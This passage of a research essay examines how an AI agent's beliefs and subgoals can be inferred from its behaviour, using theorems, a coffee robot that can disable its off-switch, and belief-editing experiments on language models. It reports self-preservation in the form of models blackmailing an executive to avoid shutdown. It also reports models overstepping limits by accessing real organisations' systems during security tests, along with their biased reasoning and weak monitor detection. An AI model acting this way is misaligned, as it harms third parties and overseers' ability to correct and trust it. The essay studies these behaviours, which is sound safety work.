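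A further test could have the user name the explosive and say that they do *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee could not be the reason for the refusal, so the result would no longer suggest an intention to teach. But both interpretations predict this refusal, so choosing between them requires evidence of what the model recognised before anyone named the explosive.

### How a policy can reveal a model

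Ward and colleagues justify applying the test to GPT-4 by citing a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In that paper, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent adapts well enough to changes in its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices.

The theorem covers single decisions, such as predictions, that do not affect the parts of the environment the agent's utility depends on. It assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that the agent knows how its environment has changed. The agent must also choose well after every "local" change and every random mixture of local changes. A local change alters one variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable.

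Suppose the coffee robot has to report whether the hopper is full, and a correct report is worth 1. Before each report, an experimenter empties the hopper with probability *m* and tells the robot what *m* is. If the hopper would otherwise be full with probability *x*, it is full with probability (1 − *m*)*x* after this step. The best report changes from "full" to "empty" when this probability falls below 0.5. If the robot changes its report at *m* = 0.375, then *x* is 0.8.

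The same method can reveal causal links in the robot's model. The experimenter arranges a delivery of beans and repeats the test. If the robot now changes its report at *m* = 0.44, its reports imply that the hopper is full 90 per cent of the time after a delivery, so it treats deliveries as a cause of full hoppers. If it thought deliveries and full hoppers merely tended to occur together, arranging a delivery would not change that point.

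In almost every environment, questioning an optimal agent this way recovers the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent gets slightly less than the maximum utility, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

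Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and leave the environment alone. The agent sees the whole state of the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal can have several stages that the agent must complete in order, and the number of stages is its depth. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth *n*: its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover *P* from the agent's policy with an error of at most

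√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

This is largest when *P* is 0.5, which gives the following limits.

| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0 (always does as well as possible) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that often fails must therefore still have a fairly accurate model if it manages any reasonable success rate on very long goals.

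The proof recovers *P* by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the espresso machine works 70 per cent of the time. The robot must commit to getting either at most *r* coffees or more than *r*, then press the machine's button ten times. An optimal robot commits to "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less and to "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. From this switch alone, an observer can tell that the machine works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred presses, the range narrows to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent.

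A robot that wrongly believes the machine works 90 per cent of the time switches to "at most *r*" only when *r* reaches 9. When *r* is 8, it bets on getting more than eight coffees and wins 15 per cent of the time, whereas the other bet would win 85 per cent of the time, so its δ is at least 0.82. The false belief appears as incompetence, and the theorem guarantees very little about such an agent.

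The same questions can still reveal what the robot believes. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent's policy is close to optimal under its own model, the procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. This version is more useful than the main theorem for finding subgoals because it applies even when the agent's beliefs are false, as long as the agent acts consistently on them.

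They also tried a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Do capable agents have few false beliefs?

These theorems suggest that false beliefs may matter less as agents improve, because an agent that succeeds at many long tasks must have an accurate model and will therefore adopt the subgoals that would really help it. This argument has some merit. Suppose people pause a robot on 1 per cent of its steps and restart it afterwards. At depth 51 and δ = 0, the bound allows an error of up to 0.02, so the robot might believe that nobody ever pauses it. At depth 1,001, the bound is about 0.0045, which rules that belief out.

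The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not apply to permanent shutdown. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and nothing the robot does can bring it back from a permanent shutdown. The proof also relies on the agent repeatedly returning to the same state to take the same action. The theorem therefore implies nothing about whether a capable robot knows what a permanent off-switch does.

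Unfamiliar situations are also a problem, because both theorems assume competence without explaining how an agent would get it. If a robot completes a thousand errands on which nobody touches its switch, its record does not show that it would choose well if people started pressing the switch. Richens and Everitt would need to assume that competence before they could infer that the robot has an accurate belief about presses. Succeeding at many goals in one environment also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If a warning light comes on whenever the hopper runs out, the robot can believe that the light empties the hopper and still plan well until someone unplugs the light.

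Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing of a short-sighted agent's model from its behaviour. If the robot cares only about its next step and has two coffee machines, it only needs to know which one is more likely to work. Either machine's true probability of working could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore be perfect at one-step goals while knowing very little about how its environment works.

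Finally, an agent can ignore facts that make no difference to its tasks. Richens and Everitt's reconstruction covers only variables that affect the agent's utility, and it can miss a variable that changes the spread of results but not their average. A robot trained only to fetch coffee could be wrong about almost everything that happens after the coffee arrives. If someone then gives it a longer job, those errors will affect its subgoals.

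The argument is strongest for common events that the agent can experience repeatedly and that its tasks depend on, and permanent shutdown is rarely such an event.

### When several models fit the same behaviour

An observer may be unable to predict an agent's choices even if the agent's beliefs about its usual environment are correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned exactly how often patients recover with each treatment and what their blood pressure is. The patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of them had before.

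Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI has observed. The recovery rates that follow from them are:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, in the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, in the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would keep choosing treatment B, and one with the second would switch to A. An observer could not tell them apart from their earlier behaviour, because the two models differ only about patients who never had that blood pressure before.

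Sometimes an observer can still rule out a choice. The simplest way is to compare the lowest recovery rate one treatment could have with the highest the other could have. Patients who already had the new blood pressure and recovered with B made up 40 per cent of all patients, so B's recovery rate must be at least 40 per cent. For A, the equivalent figure is 20 per cent, but the 60 per cent of patients who never had that blood pressure might all recover if they had it, so A's rate could be as high as 80 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out A. If instead 90 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure and all of them recovered with B, B's rate would be at least 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent of all patients had that blood pressure and recovered with A, A's rate could then be at most 30 per cent. Any AI whose model fits these figures would choose B.

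Bellot and colleagues prove that this method gives the exact condition for ruling out a choice (Theorem 1). Watching the agent in more environments narrows the ranges, as does knowing part of the causal graph. But if the agent learns that some variable now works differently, but not how, an observer cannot rule out any choice (Theorem 3). In their analysis of fairness, they similarly conclude that nobody can establish from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decision would have been different if the same person had belonged to another group.

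All of this assumes the observer can measure the agent's utility. If the medical AI is pursuing a goal other than recovery, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to recovery, the observer can't use the AI's past choices to rule out any future ones.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model, and their own procedure infers the model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy therefore needs either the goal or the model to infer the other.

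Suppose a robot always picks the option that brings the most coffee. It may value coffee and choose well, or it may hate coffee and always choose the option it likes least. The robot would act identically in every environment either way, so no behavioural experiment could tell the two explanations apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because the second explanation can be about as simple as the first. An observer has to assume something about how the agent reasons or what it wants.

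One reasonable approach is to give the agent a task whose goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this with people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players' goal was clear, so their steering mistakes could reveal how they thought the controls worked. For the coffee robot, an observer could first reward it for correct reports about the hopper to learn what it believes, and then use those beliefs to interpret what it does when it isn't being rewarded for reports.

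Decision theorists derive beliefs from choices in a different way. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the person behaves as if they were maximising expected utility under a unique set of probabilities. More recently, according to Bellot and colleagues, *Subjective Causality* (2024), by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont, showed that a causal model can describe the behaviour of an agent that satisfies such axioms. This would give an observer the agent's own causal beliefs, true or false, which are needed to identify its subgoals. Richens and colleagues object that most current AI systems violate the axioms. They add that someone might fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so a good fit does not show that the agent has learned anything about the world.

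Some recent methods look for intentions directly. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) watch an agent and record how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next. A person then suggests a goal the agent might have, and the method scores the agent's intention as the probability that it will reach that goal from its current state. The method needs no experiments or access to the agent's code. But an outcome can score highly even if the agent does nothing to bring it about. A coffee robot that ignores a 5 per cent risk of being switched off would score about 0.95 for staying on.

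*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) uses experiments to infer what an agent wants. For example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs, and an experimenter can find out which effect a smoker wants by changing each one separately. A smoker who wants the pleasure would quit if smoking stopped being pleasant, but would continue if it stopped leaving tar. The paper also shows how to detect the presence of an agent. If a heater tends to be on when the weather is cold, and nothing in the heating system connects the two, someone may be adjusting it to keep the room warm.

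Their method assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph, and they leave mistaken agents to future work. This assumption fails for the man in the Dieter's Dilemma, who diets to lower a chemical in his blood because he wrongly believes that lowering it will make him healthy. The method tests only the real effects of an action, so it would test the chemical and find that he stops dieting once the chemical is sure to be low. It would never test his health, which dieting does not affect, so it would miss the reason he cares about the chemical.

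### Diagnosing a robot that leaves its switch alone

Consider again the robot that delivers one coffee an hour. The true risk that someone switches it off for good is 5 per cent each hour, and disabling the switch means giving up one coffee. The robot leaves the switch alone, and there are four possible explanations:

- **It thinks presses are rare.** It looks 13 hours ahead but puts the risk at 1 per cent, so it expects disabling the switch to save only 0.87 coffees.
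- **It expects a restart.** It looks 13 hours ahead and knows the risk, but it believes that someone will restart it at once after any press, so it expects to save nothing.
- **It plans briefly.** It is right about the switch but looks only 6 hours ahead, so it expects to save 0.97 coffees.
- **It accepts being stopped.** It looks 13 hours ahead and correctly expects to save 3.75 coffees, but it gives priority to the person's decision.

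Definition 13 cannot distinguish these robots. None of them is trying to stay on, and none would act differently if the results of its present policy were guaranteed. The observer has to change the robots' beliefs one at a time. The table shows what each robot does after it is told something new, assuming it believes what it is told and its other beliefs stay the same.

| Robot | The risk is 5% an hour | Nobody will restart it | The only press will come in hour 3 | The only press will come in hour 8 |
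|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks presses are rare | Disables | Leaves alone | Disables | Disables |
| Expects a restart | Leaves alone | Disables | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Plans briefly | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Disables | Waits, then disables in hour 4 |
| Accepts being stopped | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

These results give an intervention for each pair:

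| Pair of explanations | What to tell the robot | It disables the switch if |
|---|---|---|
| Rare presses or a restart | The risk is 5% an hour | It thought presses were rare |
| Rare presses or brief planning | The risk is 5% an hour | It thought presses were rare |
| Rare presses or acceptance | The risk is 5% an hour | It thought presses were rare |
| A restart or brief planning | Nobody will restart it | It expected a restart |
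| A restart or acceptance | Nobody will restart it | It expected a restart |
| Brief planning or acceptance | The only press will come in hour 3 | It plans briefly |

The press in hour 8 also helps check the planning horizon. At first, the robot with the short horizon sees no reason to disable the switch. By hour 4 it foresees losing two coffees, more than the one it would give up by disabling the switch, so it disables it then. A robot with a longer horizon would have done this at the start.

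A robot can also have two false beliefs at once. If it thinks presses are rare and expects a restart, it will leave the switch alone after each of the four messages, like a robot that accepts being stopped. It disables the switch only after learning both the true risk and that nobody will restart it. An observer should therefore correct all the suspected errors together before concluding that a robot accepts being stopped.

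An agent's acceptance of shutdown may depend on a belief. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person because it trusts their judgement. An experimenter can test for this by showing the robot that the person presses the switch at random. A robot that defers only because it trusts the person will then disable the switch, while one that values human control for its own sake will still leave it alone.

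Offering the robot a harmless precaution can help to check what it believes about presses without telling it anything. Suppose a press causes a spill as bad as losing 0.1 coffees, and fitting a lid that prevents the spill is as bad as losing 0.02. The robot that thinks presses are rare expects the lid to save only 0.012 coffees, so it refuses the lid. The other three robots fit it. A robot with Armstrong's compensating reward would also refuse, because the compensation covers the spill. Telling the robot the true risk distinguishes these two cases, because the robot that thought presses were rare then disables its switch, while the compensated robot still does nothing. However, a robot that does nothing may not have believed the message.

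## Changing what a language model believes and watching what it does

If a subgoal depends on a belief, changing the belief should change what the agent does. Language models are convenient for testing this because an experimenter can state a fact in the prompt, train the model on text that assumes the fact, or edit a transcript of what the model has seen and rerun the model from that point. Checking whether the belief has changed is harder, because a model can repeat a claim without relying on it.

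Even a real change in belief may be too small to affect a choice. Suppose someone tells the coffee robot that it is in a mock kitchen, where nothing belongs to anyone. The hopper is empty, and the only beans are in a cupboard that would belong to the neighbours if the kitchen were real. Making coffee adds 1 to the robot's utility, and taking beans from real neighbours subtracts *h*. If the robot assigns probability *b* to the kitchen being real, taking the beans has an expected utility of 1 − *hb*, and leaving them has an expected utility of 0.

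| Cost of taking real neighbours' beans, *h* | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them |
| 1.05 | Takes them | Takes them | Leaves them |
| 2 | Takes them | Leaves them | Leaves them |

An experimenter who raised the middle robot's estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 would see no change in its behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on whether the robot believes the kitchen is real. The robot stops only when its estimate is above about 0.95.

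In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) recommend experiments of this kind for telling whether an AI system deceives people on purpose. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. For language models, they suggest varying a situation slightly in ways that should change the model's beliefs and measuring how its actions change. They warn that it is often unclear whether a prompt has changed what a model believes, got it to lie, or led it to play a character.

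### Telling the model that the situation is real

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known test of this kind. A language model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads and sends email at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is going to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair. The experimenters look for runs in which the model threatens to expose the affair to stop the shutdown.

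Models sometimes recognise such a scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Lynch and colleagues found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, compared with about 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it thought it was being tested.

We would expect this if the model blackmailed Kyle to avoid a shutdown it believed was real. But it is a correlation, because the experimenters did not choose what the model believed in each run. When the model reasons more carefully, it may be more likely both to notice that the emails look staged and to reject blackmail. The model might also call the situation a test because it has already decided not to threaten anyone.

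Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to change the belief directly. They trained a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, called a tag. In some runs they added a statement that the mailbox was a live company account and that the notices about the time came from an automatic scheduler. They put this statement in the tag, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), or the user's message.

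| Where the prompt said that the situation was real | Runs with blackmail, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 |
| In the tag | 8 |
| In the system prompt | 13 |
| In the user's message | 20 |

The statement had no clear effect. Even the largest increase, from 13 runs to 20, was about 6 percentage points with a standard error of more than 4, so chance could easily explain it.

This result is weak evidence about the gap that Lynch and colleagues found. Without any added statement, the model called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. Even if the statement had removed the suspicion in all five, and this had raised the blackmail rate in those runs from 6.5 to 55 per cent, it would have added only two or three cases of blackmail, too few to detect. A better experiment would start with a model that usually suspects it is being tested. Sutradhar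 and Roger also do not claim that their model believed the statement, since it could have gone along with it for other reasons.

Adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model to put practical results above ethical concerns raised blackmail from 11 to 23 runs out of 60. When the same goal appeared in the tag as a fact about Alex, the count was 14. Three other added goals, including one about keeping up service to clients, did not raise blackmail. The sentence that raised the count to 23 told the model what to value, so it may have changed the model's goal rather than its beliefs about the situation.

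### Training a belief into a model

In synthetic-document finetuning, researchers train a model further on generated articles, textbook passages and scripts that all treat a chosen claim as true. They want the model to use the claim as it uses anything else it learned in training, without being reminded of it.

Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models in this way, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They also developed a method that requires training only one model for many facts, which produced the model in the blackmail test. They trained it on documents about many facts, and before each document they put a tag containing its fact. They could then put a new fact in the tag and see whether the model used it. For example, if the tag says that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, a model that believes this should allow for the altitude when asked to help plan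 a trip to Canada's capital.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B acted on new facts without mentioning the tag 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86 per cent of the time. In another test, a user challenged the model's answer twice. The untrained model still asserted the false fact after the second challenge in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for a version trained by the cheaper method.

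A model can also act on a fact because it treats the tag as an instruction, in which case it may write something like "the provided facts state". Sutradhar and Roger count answers that cite the prompt in this way as failures. They were common in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90 per cent of new facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. A further round of training rewarded models for not mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger note that this could teach a model to hide where it got a fact without strengthening its belief in the fact.

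The researchers therefore also examined the smaller model's internal activity with a tool that converts the activity into likely words. When the untrained model read a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. After training, these words hardly ever appeared, whether the fact was true or false. This makes it less likely that the model was privately rejecting the fact, though a search for particular words could miss other signs of disbelief.

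Training can also change beliefs that the experimenter didn't mean to change. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave these things an average probability of 0.8 per cent. The models trained on a single false fact gave 34 per cent, and the model trained by the cheaper method gave 12 per cent. If such a model then adopts or drops a subgoal, the cause could be the fact it learned or a general tendency to accept odd claims. A control model trained on an unrelated false fact would help distinguish these causes.

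### Beliefs that come with a character

Training can also give a model a belief that the training text rarely states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on about 340 short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of replies from the viewpoint of someone with one belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or capable. The models then more often chose answers that fitted the belief when asked about other things, such as how they would cope with a situation or why an event had happened. The share of such answers rose by 14 to 24 percentage points on average.

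The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues compared "incapable" and "capable" versions of three models on factual questions that both versions could answer correctly. When the models could also say "I don't know", the incapable version did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one. Without that option, the two versions got about equally many questions right, so the training had not removed the knowledge. The incapable version was also more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

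This fits the prediction well. If a model gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that underestimates its ability will therefore withhold answers that would have raised its score, just as the coffee robot leaves its switch alone if it wrongly thinks that disabling it won't work.

But the models may have learned to speak like an unsure person without estimating their chances. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. In one check on Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted each reply's likelihood after a neutral opening. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make certain replies more likely in any situation.

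Some of Wu and colleagues' other predictions failed. Models trained to see themselves as unlovable showed no clear difference in behaviour from those trained to see themselves as lovable. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

Putting the beliefs in the prompt instead of training them in reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so prompting can change what a model does. The blackmail test may have failed because, in most runs, the model gave no sign of lacking the belief the test targeted.

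### Removing the reasons a model gives

A model in the blackmail scenario sometimes writes that its survival comes first. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences affect its decision. They used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript. They took 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four open models and reran the model 100 times from each sentence of its reasoning.

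Deleting a sentence is not enough, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They sorted the final responses into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown, and measured a sentence's importance as

*D*(*p* without the idea ‖ *p* with the sentence),

where *p* gives the probability of each kind of response and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures closeness in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It is zero if removing the idea makes no difference.

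Sentences about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two possible outcomes, a change in the probability of one from 50 to 53 per cent would give about 0.002. The models also dropped these sentences after only one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had more influence.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part. Their method removes a statement from the reasoning but leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt. A model could still threaten Kyle to stay on without writing that its survival matters. An experimenter could test for that subgoal by adding an email that cancels the shutdown and seeing whether the blackmail stops. This would be a test of behavioural intention. In the shutdown tests, guaranteeing the maths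 answers had a similar effect on resistance.

They also found that the source of an edit matters. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by hand or copied from other transcripts usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model produced when rerun from the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. One reason is that when a sentence does not fit the preceding reasoning, the model often continues without using it or soon overrides it. A sentence the model produces may also include more than the intended doubt, such as the start of a different plan. So a belief could still affect the model's decision even when a handwritten edit expressing it has no effect.

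### The Anthropic incidents

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic at first attributed this mainly to a false belief. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) says that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reports one exception, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on, in some runs because it assumed the real company was taking part.

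In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It now attributes the models' behavior to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. The assessment also adds a fourth incident, but its main experiments concern the first three.

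Both accounts come from Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

The strongest evidence of biased reasoning comes from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real at only 1 per cent of its steps.

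The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence for this built up. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. Fewer than 200 steps later, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

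So far, we have treated beliefs as fixed when an agent chooses its subgoals. Here the plan also seems to have affected what the model said it believed. An observer who accepted the stated belief would find the plan reasonable, as Anthropic's monitoring showed. The monitoring system flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

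The belief may also have begun as a sensible habit. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain. They would then also reach it in situations where it was false. This would better explain why Mythos 5 first held the belief than why it kept it despite so much contrary evidence.

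### Changing the evidence in the transcripts

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two points early in its transcript, one before it had done anything harmful and one where it was about to commit to its plan. The experimenters edited the preceding output to make the systems look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

At the second point, evidence of reality raised the share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed near 45 per cent. At the first point, this share was between 74 and 89 per cent, with no significant difference between the real-looking and simulated-looking versions. (It counts all actions outside the test environment, including ones that did no harm.)

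Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When Anthropic added a line saying the system was live on the public internet and not an imitation, the model never continued with its original approach, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. In follow-up questions, it answered 89 per cent of the time that the target was a real company, but 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. Anthropic tested both beliefs by adding information to the transcript.

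| What Anthropic added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, the model used almost all its remaining actions only to read information. It already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this gave it no new reason to stop. It had been relying on the belief that it had permission, and undermining that belief changed what it did. However, the notice and the message are also orders, so part of their effect may be obedience. A neutral document showing that the company had never heard of the exercise would better isolate the effect of the belief.

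The third model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. With this model, the experimenters could also write a conclusion directly into its reasoning. The model stopped in every run when the reasoning began by stating that the situation was real, in 14 per cent of runs when the opening was neutral, and in none when it began by stating that the situation was simulated.

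The research model also often gave up its task when it had an easy way to do so. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In runs starting from the point where its assigned target went down, it always ended the exercise within four turns. In runs starting from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the exercise within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The original run offered no such option, and this seems to have affected the model's choice as well as what it believed about the targets.

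### Believing that nothing is real

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident to test other models. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had said the situation was fake in some way. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computer systems were real but decided the people it met were bots or actors.

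This pattern is the opposite of the one in the blackmail scenario, where Claude Opus 4 did more harm when it said that the situation was real. The agent's reasons for acting can explain the difference. If the shutdown is fictional, blackmail gains the model nothing, and a model that suspects a test may also want to behave well in front of its examiners. In a security exercise, the task still counts if everything is simulated, but outsiders are harmed only if the systems are real. Disbelief therefore removes a reason for the harmful action in the first case and a reason against it in the second. Predicting the effect of a belief requires knowing which kind of reason it changes.

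These results are also correlations, and the models that called the simulated tests fake were right. A model that called a test fake might have acted the same way whatever it believed, so the edited transcripts provide stronger evidence.

### Why more evidence did not stop Mythos 5

Mythos 5 may not have relied on the belief it stated. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called the environment simulated, these descriptions suggested that it was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. If the model had been certain all along that the environment was real, the unambiguous line would have given it no new information, yet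 that line stopped it. The model may have had doubts that it did not express, or the line may have removed an excuse that it needed to continue.

Alternatively, the model may have favoured its plan under either belief. In five places, the model reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although none of these steps was harmful. It cannot have been completely indifferent, because it gave up its original route once it was told plainly. But like the middle robot at the start, it may have needed to be nearly certain before it stopped.

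The rise from 11 to 88 per cent is in the share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real. The probability it gave to this may have stayed low. In one follow-up exchange, it put the probability at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was continuing. At 5 per cent, the robot would still take its neighbours' beans even if, should the neighbours be real, it would lose ten times as much as it would gain from the coffee. When Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, evidence that the situation was real raised the share of answers acknowledging that they might only from 10 to 17 per cent, with wide margins of error.

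Momentum also played a part. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered and counted how often the model stopped.

| Turns taken by the model after the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own work weakened a clear instruction, and evidence about reality may lose influence in the same way. But momentum from earlier turns doesn't fully explain why the model was already going beyond its test environment before it had done anything harmful. The transcript alone doesn't explain it either. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn about 23 per cent of the time, while Opus 5, given the same transcript, declined every time. This comparison is not quite fair, since a model may be less inclined to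 continue another model's work than its own.

Finally, the edits may have been too weak. Macar and colleagues' results are a good reason to suspect this when an edit has no effect. Anthropic changed the evidence and left the model to draw its own conclusion, so the model could still dismiss the evidence as part of a very thorough simulation. The edits changed what it wrote, but they may not have changed its estimate by much. When Anthropic wrote the conclusion into the research model's reasoning, that model stopped every time, though it was a different model at a different point in a different task.

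The model probably needed to be nearly certain that the systems were real before it would stop, and its commitment to the task probably biased its reading of the evidence, which kept it from becoming that certain. This explains why it gave up its original route after the unambiguous line but not after the weaker cues. Momentum may also have contributed by making new evidence count for less as the run went on.

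To test this explanation, an experimenter could add increasingly strong evidence, ask separate copies of the model for a probability each time, and note when the behaviour changes. If the model relies on its stated belief, it should stop at about the same probability however it receives the evidence. If it stops at 30 per cent after one kind of evidence but continues at 90 per cent after another, its stated probability does not determine its actions. The experimenter could then repeat the test several turns after showing the evidence. If the model became less likely to stop while its stated probability held steady, momentum would be the better explanation. If both fell, the model would be reasoning its way back to its old belief.
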